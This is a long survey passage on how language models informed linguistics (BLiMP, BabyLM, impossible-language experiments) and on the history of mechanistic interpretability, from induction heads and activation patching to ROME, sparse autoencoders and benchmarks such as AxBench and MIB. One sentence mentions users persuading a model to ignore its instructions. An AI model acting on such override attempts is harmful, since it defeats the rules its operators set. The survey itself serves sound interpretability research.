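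On BLiMP, the LSTM, trained on 83 million tokens, and Transformer-XL, trained on 103 million, both scored about 70%, well above chance but 19 points below adults. They had roughly as much text as a child receives, though theirs came from Wikipedia. Linzen and Baroni also describe a study by Richard Futrell and colleagues in which two models learned from much less text than that LSTM. Only the one that processed words according to a correct parse tree tracked sentence structure properly, and it did no better than the LSTM. A built-in bias towards syntax can apparently replace some training data.

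*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) lists entries to the first challenge, whose methods included reordering sentences by difficulty and starting with grammar induction, the task of working out a grammar from text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) covers the second round, held at the CoNLL conference. A high score would weaken the claim that a learner needs billions of words, but it wouldn't show that children learn the same way, because entrants can use any method within the limits.

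### Impossible languages

Chomsky and others raised another objection, that language models would learn languages no human could learn as well as they learn English, and so reveal nothing about human language. In a 2023 newspaper article, Chomsky and two co-authors called the models "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) found that the only experiment cited for such claims used recurrent networks, and tested the claim on a small version of GPT-2.

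They trained a new model from scratch on each of several altered versions of the BabyLM text. In some, they shuffled each sentence at random or applied the same shuffle to all sentences of the same length. In others, they shuffled tokens only within short windows or reversed all or part of the sentence. The subtlest versions replaced the verb ending with a separate marker, S for singular or P for plural. The control language put the marker directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". The impossible version put it four words later, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". This version counts as impossible because linguists often claim that no human language has rules based on counting words.

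Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better:

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log_2 p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}$$

Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, for which larger windows gave higher perplexity. Ordinary English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. Reversed sentences were much closer to their control, and the counting languages differed very little from theirs.

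The result for random shuffling is less informative than it looks. Ten different words have $10!$ possible orders, so a random order can add up to $\log_2(10!)$, or about 22 bits, of uncertainty that no learner could remove. The other changes are reversible, so an ideal learner that knew the rule could predict the altered text as well as the original. The higher perplexities on those texts therefore reflect a learning bias in GPT-2. Kallini and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from locality, since words that help predict one another are usually close together in real languages, and shuffling separates them.

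For the counting languages, the researchers also measured the probability each model gave to the marker in the correct position. The control model did best, but the others learned the counting rule too. To find out how the models did this, the researchers copied internal vectors from a sentence with a plural subject into the model as it processed a singular one, and checked whether it switched to the plural marker. All three models passed along information about grammatical number in much the same way, although the control model learned to do so sooner. These results are evidence against the claim that the models learn all languages equally well, but they also show that GPT-2 can learn a rule that humans supposedly cannot.

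Tim Hunter objected in the title of a 2025 article that Kallini and colleagues "do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones". A constituency-based rule refers to the phrases of a sentence. The control marker always follows the verb immediately, so its position can also be described by counting, with a count of zero. The comparison might then show only that a short distance is easier than a long one. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) accepts this criticism but adds that Hunter's reanalysis leaves open whether models prefer phrase-based rules, as humans supposedly do.

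Other researchers repeated the experiment in more languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that GPT-2 tends to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but that some impossible languages had lower perplexity than some real ones, so no perplexity threshold separated the two groups. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compares learning curves within and across languages and concludes that the models do not distinguish real languages from impossible ones.

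Comparing perplexity across languages is a demanding test, because perplexity also depends on the language and the text. In *Anything Goes?*, Arabic had the highest perplexity of the real languages and Chinese the lowest, yet children learn both. Comparing each language with an altered version of itself avoids this problem and is usually more favourable to the models. There are exceptions, such as an impossible version of Italian that had slightly lower perplexity than real Italian.

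### The positions in 2025 and 2026

Linguists now discuss language models much more openly than one would expect from Baroni's counts. In 2025 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published "How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models", a long article by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both worked on the impossible-languages study, and invited commentaries on the article. *A conclusive remark on linguistic theorizing and language modeling* (2025) is part of a similar exchange in the *Italian Journal of Linguistics*. These discussions show that linguists are interested in language models, but they don't show how many use networks in their own research.

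Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answered their commentators in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, written as a friendly conversation between a formal linguist and a computational one. They reject the idea that language models cannot be linguistically competent because, like much simpler earlier models, they learn statistics from strings of words. Results on BLiMP support them, since GPT-2 scored 20 points higher than the five-word model although both learned from strings. They also reject the assumption that the research of 2026 marks the limit of what models can contribute to linguistics.

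In his commentary *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) calls it unscientific to judge a model by whether it conforms to one theory of grammar, and warns that doing so could isolate linguists from other language scientists. He also addresses the finding that language models without further training seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical, even though their probabilities distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. He argues that young children can't make such explicit judgements either, yet are still competent users of language.

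Sceptics raise several objections. Johan Bolhuis, Andrea Moro and colleagues argue that a model of human language must also explain which languages humans cannot learn. GPT-2's partial success with counting rules gives this objection some support. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, whom Lupyan quotes, still hold that models "only manipulate the form of language". This is Bender and Koller's point, and it doesn't depend on grammar scores. After Steven Piantadosi claimed that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach, other linguists published replies, including *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023).

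*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* questions whether grammaticality can be inferred from probability at all. A grammatical sentence can be improbable because its words are rare or its content is odd. Minimal pairs control for much of this by keeping length and vocabulary nearly the same, so the objection is weaker against BLiMP than against comparisons between whole languages.

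The better models that Futrell and Mahowald hope for would also leave a difficulty that Baroni had raised. If researchers keep changing an architecture until it learns what people learn and fails where they do, the explanation lies in those changes. Linguists can use such a model as a theory only if someone states what the changes are and why they work.

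## The meeting with mechanistic interpretability, 2020 to 2026

While linguists debated what language models could contribute to their subject, a second group of researchers, many of them from computer vision or AI safety, had begun to study how the same models worked internally. They called their work mechanistic interpretability. Their methods soon overlapped with those of earlier interpretability research in NLP, but for some years the two groups published in different places, and many people in NLP did not know the other group existed.

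### From pictures to text

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) opened the Circuits thread, a series of online articles in which researchers at OpenAI studied networks that classify images. Olah and colleagues claimed that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect these features, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. A curve detector, for example, is a feature that responds to curves in an image and feeds into features for more complex shapes. A circuit is a small part of the network, made of connected features, that carries out a particular task.

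Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, saliency was then the dominant way to interpret vision models, and researchers were becoming sceptical of it. The distinction would have meant less in NLP, where researchers already worked mostly with probes, attention maps and individual neurons. But machine learning researchers took little notice of NLP. At ICML 2020, one of the main machine learning conferences, over three times as many papers cited the leading vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

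Several people from the Circuits thread moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and began studying language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described their aim as reverse engineering, like trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would help explain safety problems in current models and anticipate new ones. They started with transformers of at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. These small transformers also had no feed-forward layers, which in a normal transformer process each word's vector separately.

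Each part of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. This lets one multiply out the whole computation and study each path from input to output separately. In a model with one attention layer, the scores for the next word after position $i$ are

$$\text{scores}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

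Here $t_j$ marks which word is at position $j$, $W_E$ turns that word into a vector, and $W_U$ turns a vector into scores for all possible next words. $A^h_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and $W^h_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. The first term depends only on the current word, so it can encode that *Obama* often follows *Barack*. Each head adds patterns in which an earlier word and the current word together make some next word more likely, so the model is close to a large table of word combinations.

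### Induction heads

With two layers, something new becomes possible. Suppose a text contains the sequence A B and later A again. An induction head makes the model more likely to continue with B, whatever A and B are. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it works as follows:

1. At the first *sat*, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous word and adds a record of it to the vector. The vector now contains the information that *cat* came just before.
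2. At the second *cat*, the induction head attends to the position whose vector records a preceding *cat*, which is *sat*.
3. It copies *sat* to the output and so raises the probability of *sat* as the next word.

Step 2 uses the record from step 1, so it must happen in a later layer. This explains why Elhage and colleagues found these heads only in models with at least two attention layers. NLP researchers had already described many predictable attention heads, including the ones in BERT that link objects to their verbs, but Elhage and colleagues went further by explaining how two heads in different layers work together.

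*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. The paper measured this ability as the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th, so a lower score means more in-context learning. For example, made-up losses of 2.6 at the 500th token and 3.0 at the 50th would give a score of −0.4.

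Olsson et al. (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved suddenly early in training, and induction heads formed at the same time. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form sooner or later, the timing of the improvement changed to match. In small models, switching the heads off at test time greatly reduced in-context learning.

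Olsson and colleagues considered this evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mainly correlational for large models, where something else that changes at the same time might be responsible. Their measure of in-context learning also favours the hypothesis somewhat. Texts repeat names and phrases, so a head that only copies earlier sequences would lower the loss on later words. Such copying is much less than learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which is what many people mean by in-context learning.

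*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, a control missing from some earlier interventions, made little difference. This establishes that induction heads matter for this task, though artificial sequences suit them well. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) examines why induction heads form and finds that they take longer to emerge when the context is longer.

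### What the feed-forward layers store

Elhage and colleagues called the omission of feed-forward layers a major weakness. An NLP group had published a study of these layers a year earlier. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that they hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, although most analysts had studied attention. Leaving out constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

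$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. Each key $k_i$ acts as a pattern detector, and each value $v_i$ is what the layer adds when the pattern is present. If $x \cdot k_1 = 0.2$, $x \cdot k_2 = 1.5$ and $x \cdot k_3 = -1$, the output is $0.2\,v_1 + 1.5\,v_2$.

Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer language model, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every key. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in *substitutes*. Higher layers had more patterns based on meaning, such as texts about television shows. The researchers interpreted each key's value by converting it into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the key's strongest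 example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

That is far above chance, but by this strict test more than 96% of the memories did not fit the simple account in which a memory detects a pattern and predicts the next word. One student annotated each key, using only the examples that activated it most strongly, so weaker activations may have followed other patterns. Predictions also did not usually come from a single memory. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual memory.

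### Copying a state from one run into another

Giulianelli's group had changed an LSTM's vectors along a direction found by a probe, and amnesic probing removed such directions. Activation patching, a third kind of intervention, needs no probe. The researcher runs a model on two inputs that should lead to different outputs, copies one internal state from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second output moves towards the first. Because the copied state comes from a real input, it is less likely to be unlike anything the model would produce, but combining it with the rest of another run can still be unnatural.

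*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted this from causal mediation analysis. In medicine, the method separates a drug's direct effect on a disease from indirect effects, such as that of the aspirin patients take for headaches the drug causes. The paper studied gender bias in GPT-2. Its measure $y$ is the probability of the pronoun that goes against a stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it.

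After "The nurse said that", a model gave *he* a probability of about 3.1% and *she* 22.4%, so $y = 3.1/22.4 \approx 0.14$. After "The man said that", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so $y \approx 13.1$. The total effect of changing the word is the relative increase:

$$\text{total effect} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

So far this compares only two inputs. The patch keeps the text "The nurse said that" but gives one neuron the value it had in the run with *man*. If this raised $y$ from 0.14 to 0.28 (an invented result), the neuron's indirect effect would be $0.28/0.14 - 1 = 1$. The bias measure would have doubled, but this would still be a tiny part of the total effect.

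Vig and colleagues also patched attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 selected heads had as much effect as patching all 144. They concluded that the bias is concentrated in a few components. The comparison slightly overstates this concentration, because patching all 144 heads includes many that reduce the effect, which the selection could leave out.

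Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used the same operation to test a specific algorithm. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", but the entailment reverses when both sentences contain *not*. BERT, trained on the inference dataset SNLI, got 94.4% of such pairs right without *not* and 2.2% with it. After training on some of the negated pairs, it reached 90% on new ones with different nouns.

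A simple program can solve the task by storing the relation between the two nouns and reversing it if the sentences contain *not*. To find out whether BERT does something similar, Geiger and colleagues first trained probes, which could read the relation at 34 of the 36 places they checked. Even with Hewitt and Liang's control task, they could not determine from the probes which of these places mattered.

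They then chose the vector of the hypothesis noun in the third layer and swapped it between examples. The model's answer should stay the same if the two examples have the same relation between their nouns, and flip if the relations are opposite. They tried every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps, and searched for groups in which every swap had the predicted result. The largest had 98 examples, and three others had 63, 47 and 37. If the swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below $10^{-8}$, so chance can't explain these groups. But the largest contains less than 4% of the data, so the finding is only partial, as the word "partially" in the paper's title indicates.

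Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took the method to factual knowledge. Belinkov, who had also worked on the gender study, was one of them, and they credited Vig's group for the approach. They ran a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters three times on each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts *Seattle*, and the researchers save all its internal states.
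2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes *Seattle* less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one state from the clean run.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 of these points. Restoring the output of feed-forward layers at that word recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers. Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject, which fits the account by Geva's group.

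They tested this idea by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they computed a key $k_*$ for the subject and a value $v_*$ that leads to *Paris*, and changed the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

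Multiplying by $k_*$ cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves $Wk_* + v_* - Wk_* = v_*$, as intended. The update uses the matrix $C$, which summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, to disturb the other memories as little as possible. If $C$ were the identity matrix, any key at right angles to $k_*$ would still return the same value.

In a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this figure alone is weak evidence for ROME's theory of memory. Successfully writing a new fact into a layer doesn't prove that the model had stored the old one there, and Meng and colleagues thought that any of the middle layers might work equally well. The restored runs are better evidence about the original model.

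### Four meanings of one word

By 2024, people used "mechanistic interpretability" for very different things. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish two technical senses and two cultural ones:

- In the narrow technical sense, it is research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms, at the level of its internal representations.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, including its weights and activations.
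- In the narrow cultural sense, it is any research from the community that grew up around the term.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is all research on interpreting AI, and language models in particular.

Applying these definitions to work that has already come up gives the following results.

| | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues on induction heads | yes | yes | yes | yes |
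| Vig and colleagues on gender bias | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hewitt and Manning's structural probe | no | yes | no | yes |
| CheckList's behavioural tests | no | no | no | yes |

As the second row shows, a study can be mechanistic by the strictest common definition and still fall outside the community that uses the name. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it because they account for only one step of the path.

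It became hard to distinguish mechanistic interpretability from other interpretability research by method, as a popular guide by Neel Nanda, one of the new community's best-known members, shows. In 2022 he classed activation patching as mechanistic and attributed it to the ROME paper, but classed ROME itself as not mechanistic. He wrote that the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste.

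### Rediscovery, and what the newcomers brought

Until mid-2023, the new mechanistic interpretability community shared most of its work outside the conferences, on blogs, on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum (two discussion sites), in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Many members had no background in NLP, and some had none in machine learning. They often joined because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better could reduce it. Some argued against publishing at all, because it might advance dangerous capabilities.

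The same concern also attracted funding. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, have given millions in grants for this research. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has been a main way into the field since 2021.

When mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were ignoring earlier work. In 2023 Belinkov wrote that one paper on controlling models through their representations failed to engage with a large body of research from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Others pointed to specific results that were already published.

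The history of activation patching supports only part of this complaint. Vig's and Geiger's groups had used the technique two years before ROME, and the ROME paper cited Vig. The guide from which many beginners learned omitted this credit. Belinkov's criticism concerned a research paper, though, so the problem wasn't limited to guides. Elhage and colleagues had been more careful than the complaint suggests. They said they were not claiming that all their points about transformers were new, and they linked their analysis of the simplest model to work on word embeddings by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg.

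The newcomers also had aims that few people in NLP shared. A good experiment can show whether a model encodes verb tense, but someone who worries that a future model might be dangerous needs a far more complete account of what it computes. This helps explain the interest in whole circuits and in how they form during training. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the community with the field's new popularity. They cite Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, who asked people about to start a PhD what excited them most and overwhelmingly heard "mechanistic interpretability".

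Their history is written from the NLP side. Wiegreffe had written the reply to "Attention is not Explanation", and much of the evidence for the clash comes from social media posts, where people tend to express irritation more than agreement. But they consulted Olah and Nanda, and their conclusion is conciliatory. They argue that both groups want to understand the same opaque models. They also warn that the alignment community, whose members try to make AI systems do what people intend, may one day lose interest in this research and move some of its funding elsewhere.

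### Sparse autoencoders and their forerunners

The two communities also shared an obstacle. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a label such as "the neuron for legal language" may be wrong much of the time. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. They are small networks that rewrite a vector $h$ from a language model as a combination of a few features out of a very large set:

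$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to the original, and the second pushes most features to zero. Suppose only features 7 and 12 are active for some word, with values 2.0 and 0.5. Then $\hat{h} = 2.0\,d_7 + 0.5\,d_{12} + b_d$, where $d_7$ and $d_{12}$ are columns of $W_d$. If feature 7 is active only in legal texts and feature 12 only in French ones, a person can read the vector as "legal, and slightly French". A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction.

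A 2023 report from Anthropic by Trenton Bricken and colleagues made sparse autoencoders popular, and many further studies followed. NLP researchers had wanted sparse, readable features long before then. In 2018, Anant Subramanian and colleagues presented SPINE, which used a sparse autoencoder to make ordinary word embeddings more readable. Several other groups also worked on sparse representations or sparse interventions before 2023. Applying the idea to the internal states of large language models was a real extension, because these states depend on context, whereas an ordinary embedding gives each word one fixed vector.

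Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a sparse autoencoder as a probe trained without labels, and say that many of the old objections to probes also apply to it. It assumes that a model combines its features by adding them, and the model may not use a feature that researchers can read. To find out whether it does, researchers still have to intervene on the model, which takes a lot of resources.

The sparse autoencoder's formula also closely resembles the one that Geva's group had applied to feed-forward layers. Both multiply a vector by a set of keys, remove the negative results and add up values. But a feed-forward layer is trained to help predict the next word, with no penalty for having many active memories. The original layers are therefore a natural baseline, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the two. If its finding holds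 generally, much of the interpretability is already in the model and does not require a second network.

### A panel, a rule change and a partial merger

In December 2023 the organisers of BlackboxNLP invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel at the workshop, where they discussed the divide. Nanda conceded that when his community tried to publish in peer-reviewed venues, it had mostly turned to general machine learning conferences rather than the NLP tracks and workshops that dealt with the same questions.

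ACL's preprint rules had been one deterrent, because they restricted when authors could post and publicise a paper under their own names around the time of submission. This was a serious drawback in a community used to sharing results immediately. Michael Saxon complained in 2023 that such rules put early-career researchers at a disadvantage compared with people who submitted to machine learning conferences. ACL changed the policy in 2024, and Saphra and Wiegreffe write that it no longer discourages anyone. The *BlackboxNLP* workshop still lists about as many papers for 2024 and 2025 as for earlier years, although these totals don't show who wrote the papers.

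The two groups have come closer at the newcomers' existing meetings. In 2024 ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability. Its organisers included Nanda, as well as Mor Geva, first author on the study of feed-forward memories, and Atticus Geiger, first author on the study of swapping vectors in BERT. Other meetings on mechanistic interpretability often invite speakers from NLP. Researchers from the two groups had already written papers together, including ROME, which Belinkov co-authored.

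Company laboratories have often stayed outside all these venues. OpenAI's researchers published *Zoom In* in Distill, an online journal with interactive articles. Anthropic published its studies of small transformers and induction heads, and its 2023 and 2024 reports on sparse autoencoders, on its own website. Publishing on its own site allows long texts and interactive figures, and the company can choose when to publish. It also bypasses reviewers who might have asked about earlier work. Jesse Vig worked at Salesforce, but his group's study of gender bias appeared at NeurIPS.

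Accounts differ on how widely academics adopted the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that NLP researchers increasingly used it for their own work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, think that the clash led to a productive dialogue, but that academics have not widely adopted the word. In one database of publications, they found 23 works from 2024 that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". The search misses blogs and similar work done under other names, so it measures use of the label better than the amount of research. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also write that both communities shared the goal of AI safety, which doesn't fit the people who studied agreement in Basque or word structure in Arabic translation.

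The two fields' methods have mixed more than their institutions. Researchers now often class probing as mechanistic, although NLP groups used it years before the term existed. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have even adopted gradient-based saliency, which Olah wanted to distinguish his work from. By 2026, a review of mechanistic interpretability had also included Hewitt and Liang's control tasks.

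## Shared benchmarks, replication and the demand for practical use, 2022 to 2026

By 2024, researchers trying to find where a model stores a piece of information could choose among probes, sparse autoencoders, several kinds of patching and many variants of each, but it was hard to tell which worked best. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, complain that researchers often compared new methods with older ones using improvised tests whose results may not hold elsewhere. The founders of BlackboxNLP had asked for common datasets and shared tasks after their first workshop in 2018. Several groups have since built them, and some popular methods did badly on them.

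### Swapping one direction in a vector

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of finding the direction in a model's vectors that carries a grammatical property. They took 28 of their 29 tasks from SyntaxGym, a collection of test sentences, and turned them into templates that could generate hundreds of examples. Each example pairs two grammatical sentence beginnings that call for different next words, such as "The author near the senators" (*is*) and "The authors near the senators" (*are*).

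The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on both beginnings and save the vector of one word at one layer, $h_b$ from the first run and $h_s$ from the second.
2. In the first run, replace the part of the vector that lies along the direction $a$ (a vector of length 1) with the same part from the second run.
3. Measure how far the prediction moves from *is* towards *are*.

Step 2 computes

$$h' = h_b + (h_s \cdot a - h_b \cdot a)\,a$$

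If $h_b$ is (−2, 5), $h_s$ is (3, 1) and $a$ is (1, 0), the new vector is (3, 5). Only the first number changes. Step 3 uses the log odds-ratio, where $p$ is the original model and $p'$ the altered one:

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\textit{is})}{p(\textit{are})}\cdot\frac{p'(\textit{are})}{p'(\textit{is})}\right)$$

Suppose *is* has a probability of 0.4 and *are* 0.1, and the swap reverses them. The result is $\log(4 \times 4)$, or about 2.8. A swap with no effect gives 0.

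Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Atticus Geiger's group, trains $a$ directly so that the swap produces the other word. A linear probe is trained only to distinguish the two kinds of sentence, and the difference-in-means method subtracts the average vector for one kind from the average for the other. The table gives average results for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the largest model tested.

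| Method | Log odds-ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Principal component analysis | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS leads by a wide margin before the adjustment in the last column, which adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Arora and colleagues replaced the two correct words with *dog* and *give*, retrained the methods that need training, and subtracted the effect on these arbitrary words from the effect on the real ones. This removed most of DAS's lead, leaving it more selective than the probe only in the three smallest models, which have at most 70 million parameters. DAS even found an effect in an untrained model with random weights, so a large effect under DAS is weak evidence that a model has a mechanism for the task.

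Arora and colleagues also used the benchmark to trace how one mechanism develops during training. A model should continue "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" with *any*, but with *some* if the sentence starts with *The*. In the fully trained one-billion-parameter model, information about the negation travelled from *No* to *that*, then to *has*, and then to *landed*. After 1,000 training steps, the route was more direct. The stop at *has* appeared by step 2,000 and the one at *that* by step 3,000. They concluded that the model learns such mechanisms in stages. They tested two English constructions this way, in a single model.

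### Steering, and the strength of a plain prompt

If a direction represents a concept, adding it to a model's vectors should bring the concept into the output. Researchers call this steering. The simplest form replaces each vector $h$ with $h + \alpha w$, where $w$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering works better than prompting.

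The benchmark used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two each in Google's Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The concepts came from the labels of published sparse autoencoders for these models. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote texts expressing each concept, and the methods had 144 training examples per concept. In the detection test, a method had to recognise the concept in new texts, including some that used a related word in another sense. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a random text with the concept ranks above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

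In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method tried to bring in the concept. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, $c$, relevance to the instruction, $r$, and fluency, $f$. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. An answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore scores 0.

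| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

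LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering. It came close to prompting on the smaller model but fell well behind on the larger one, mainly because prompting's score rose from about 0.7 to 1.07. Larger models may follow instructions better, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to choose a sparse autoencoder's feature also greatly improved detection but not steering. The separate scores for detection and steering reflect the long-known gap between what a representation encodes and what the model uses.

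The detection results are somewhat suspect because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it exploits regularities in machine-written text. Gururangan's group had found similar telltale patterns in sentences written by crowd workers. The steering test also favors prompting, since the obvious way to get a model to write about a topic is to ask. People hope that steering will help where prompts fail, for example when a user persuades a model to ignore its instructions, but the main experiments didn't test this.

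Wu and colleagues attributed part of the sparse autoencoders' poor performance to automatically generated feature labels, which often described single words when a more abstract label would have fitted. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov responded at EMNLP 2025 that sparse autoencoders "are good for steering – if you select the right features". Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe their work in *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They used labelled data to select and relabel the features, and came close to LoRA's score on the benchmark.

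These replies suggest that the original comparison underestimated sparse autoencoders. They don't overturn its main result, because LoRA itself had scored well below prompting. Sparse autoencoders are also less appealing if they need labelled examples for each concept, because they were valued for finding features without labels.

### Two leaderboards for finding mechanisms

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) covers a wider range of methods. Its creators include Geiger, Belinkov, Sarah Wiegreffe and David Bau, and they thank Neel Nanda for advice, so both of the communities that had clashed in 2023 contributed. Researchers had already studied two of its four tasks extensively. One is two-digit arithmetic, and the other is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the model should predict *Mary*. Mueller and colleagues chose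 the other two, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, because few or no studies had examined them. Methods that work only on the familiar tasks should do worse on these.

In the first track, a method has to find the circuit, the components and connections that perform a task. The evaluators leave the circuit $C$ intact and give everything else in the network $N$ the values it would have for a different input. If $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced, the circuit's faithfulness is

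$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

With made-up values of 4 for the full network, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, $f$ is 0.75. It can also exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out components working against the right answer might reach $m = 6$, giving 1.5. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether to welcome this, so Mueller and colleagues defined two scores, which cover circuits $C_k$ containing a share $k$ of all connections:

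$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD has a minimum of 0, for circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes. Testing circuits of many sizes prevents a method from winning because of one favorable size.

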